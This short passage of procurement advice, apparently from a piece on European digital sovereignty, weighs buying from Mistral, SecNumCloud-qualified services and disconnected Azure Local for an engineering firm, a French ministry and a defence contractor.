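An engineering company that wants a lot of computing but objects to relying on an American cloud should buy from Mistral directly and accept a smaller range of software. A French ministry needs a SecNumCloud service for its most sensitive files, so choosing a Mistral model or a Swedish data centre isn't enough. For a defence contractor, disconnected Azure Local may be worth the extra staff and idle GPUs, provided the licence keeps working without Microsoft.
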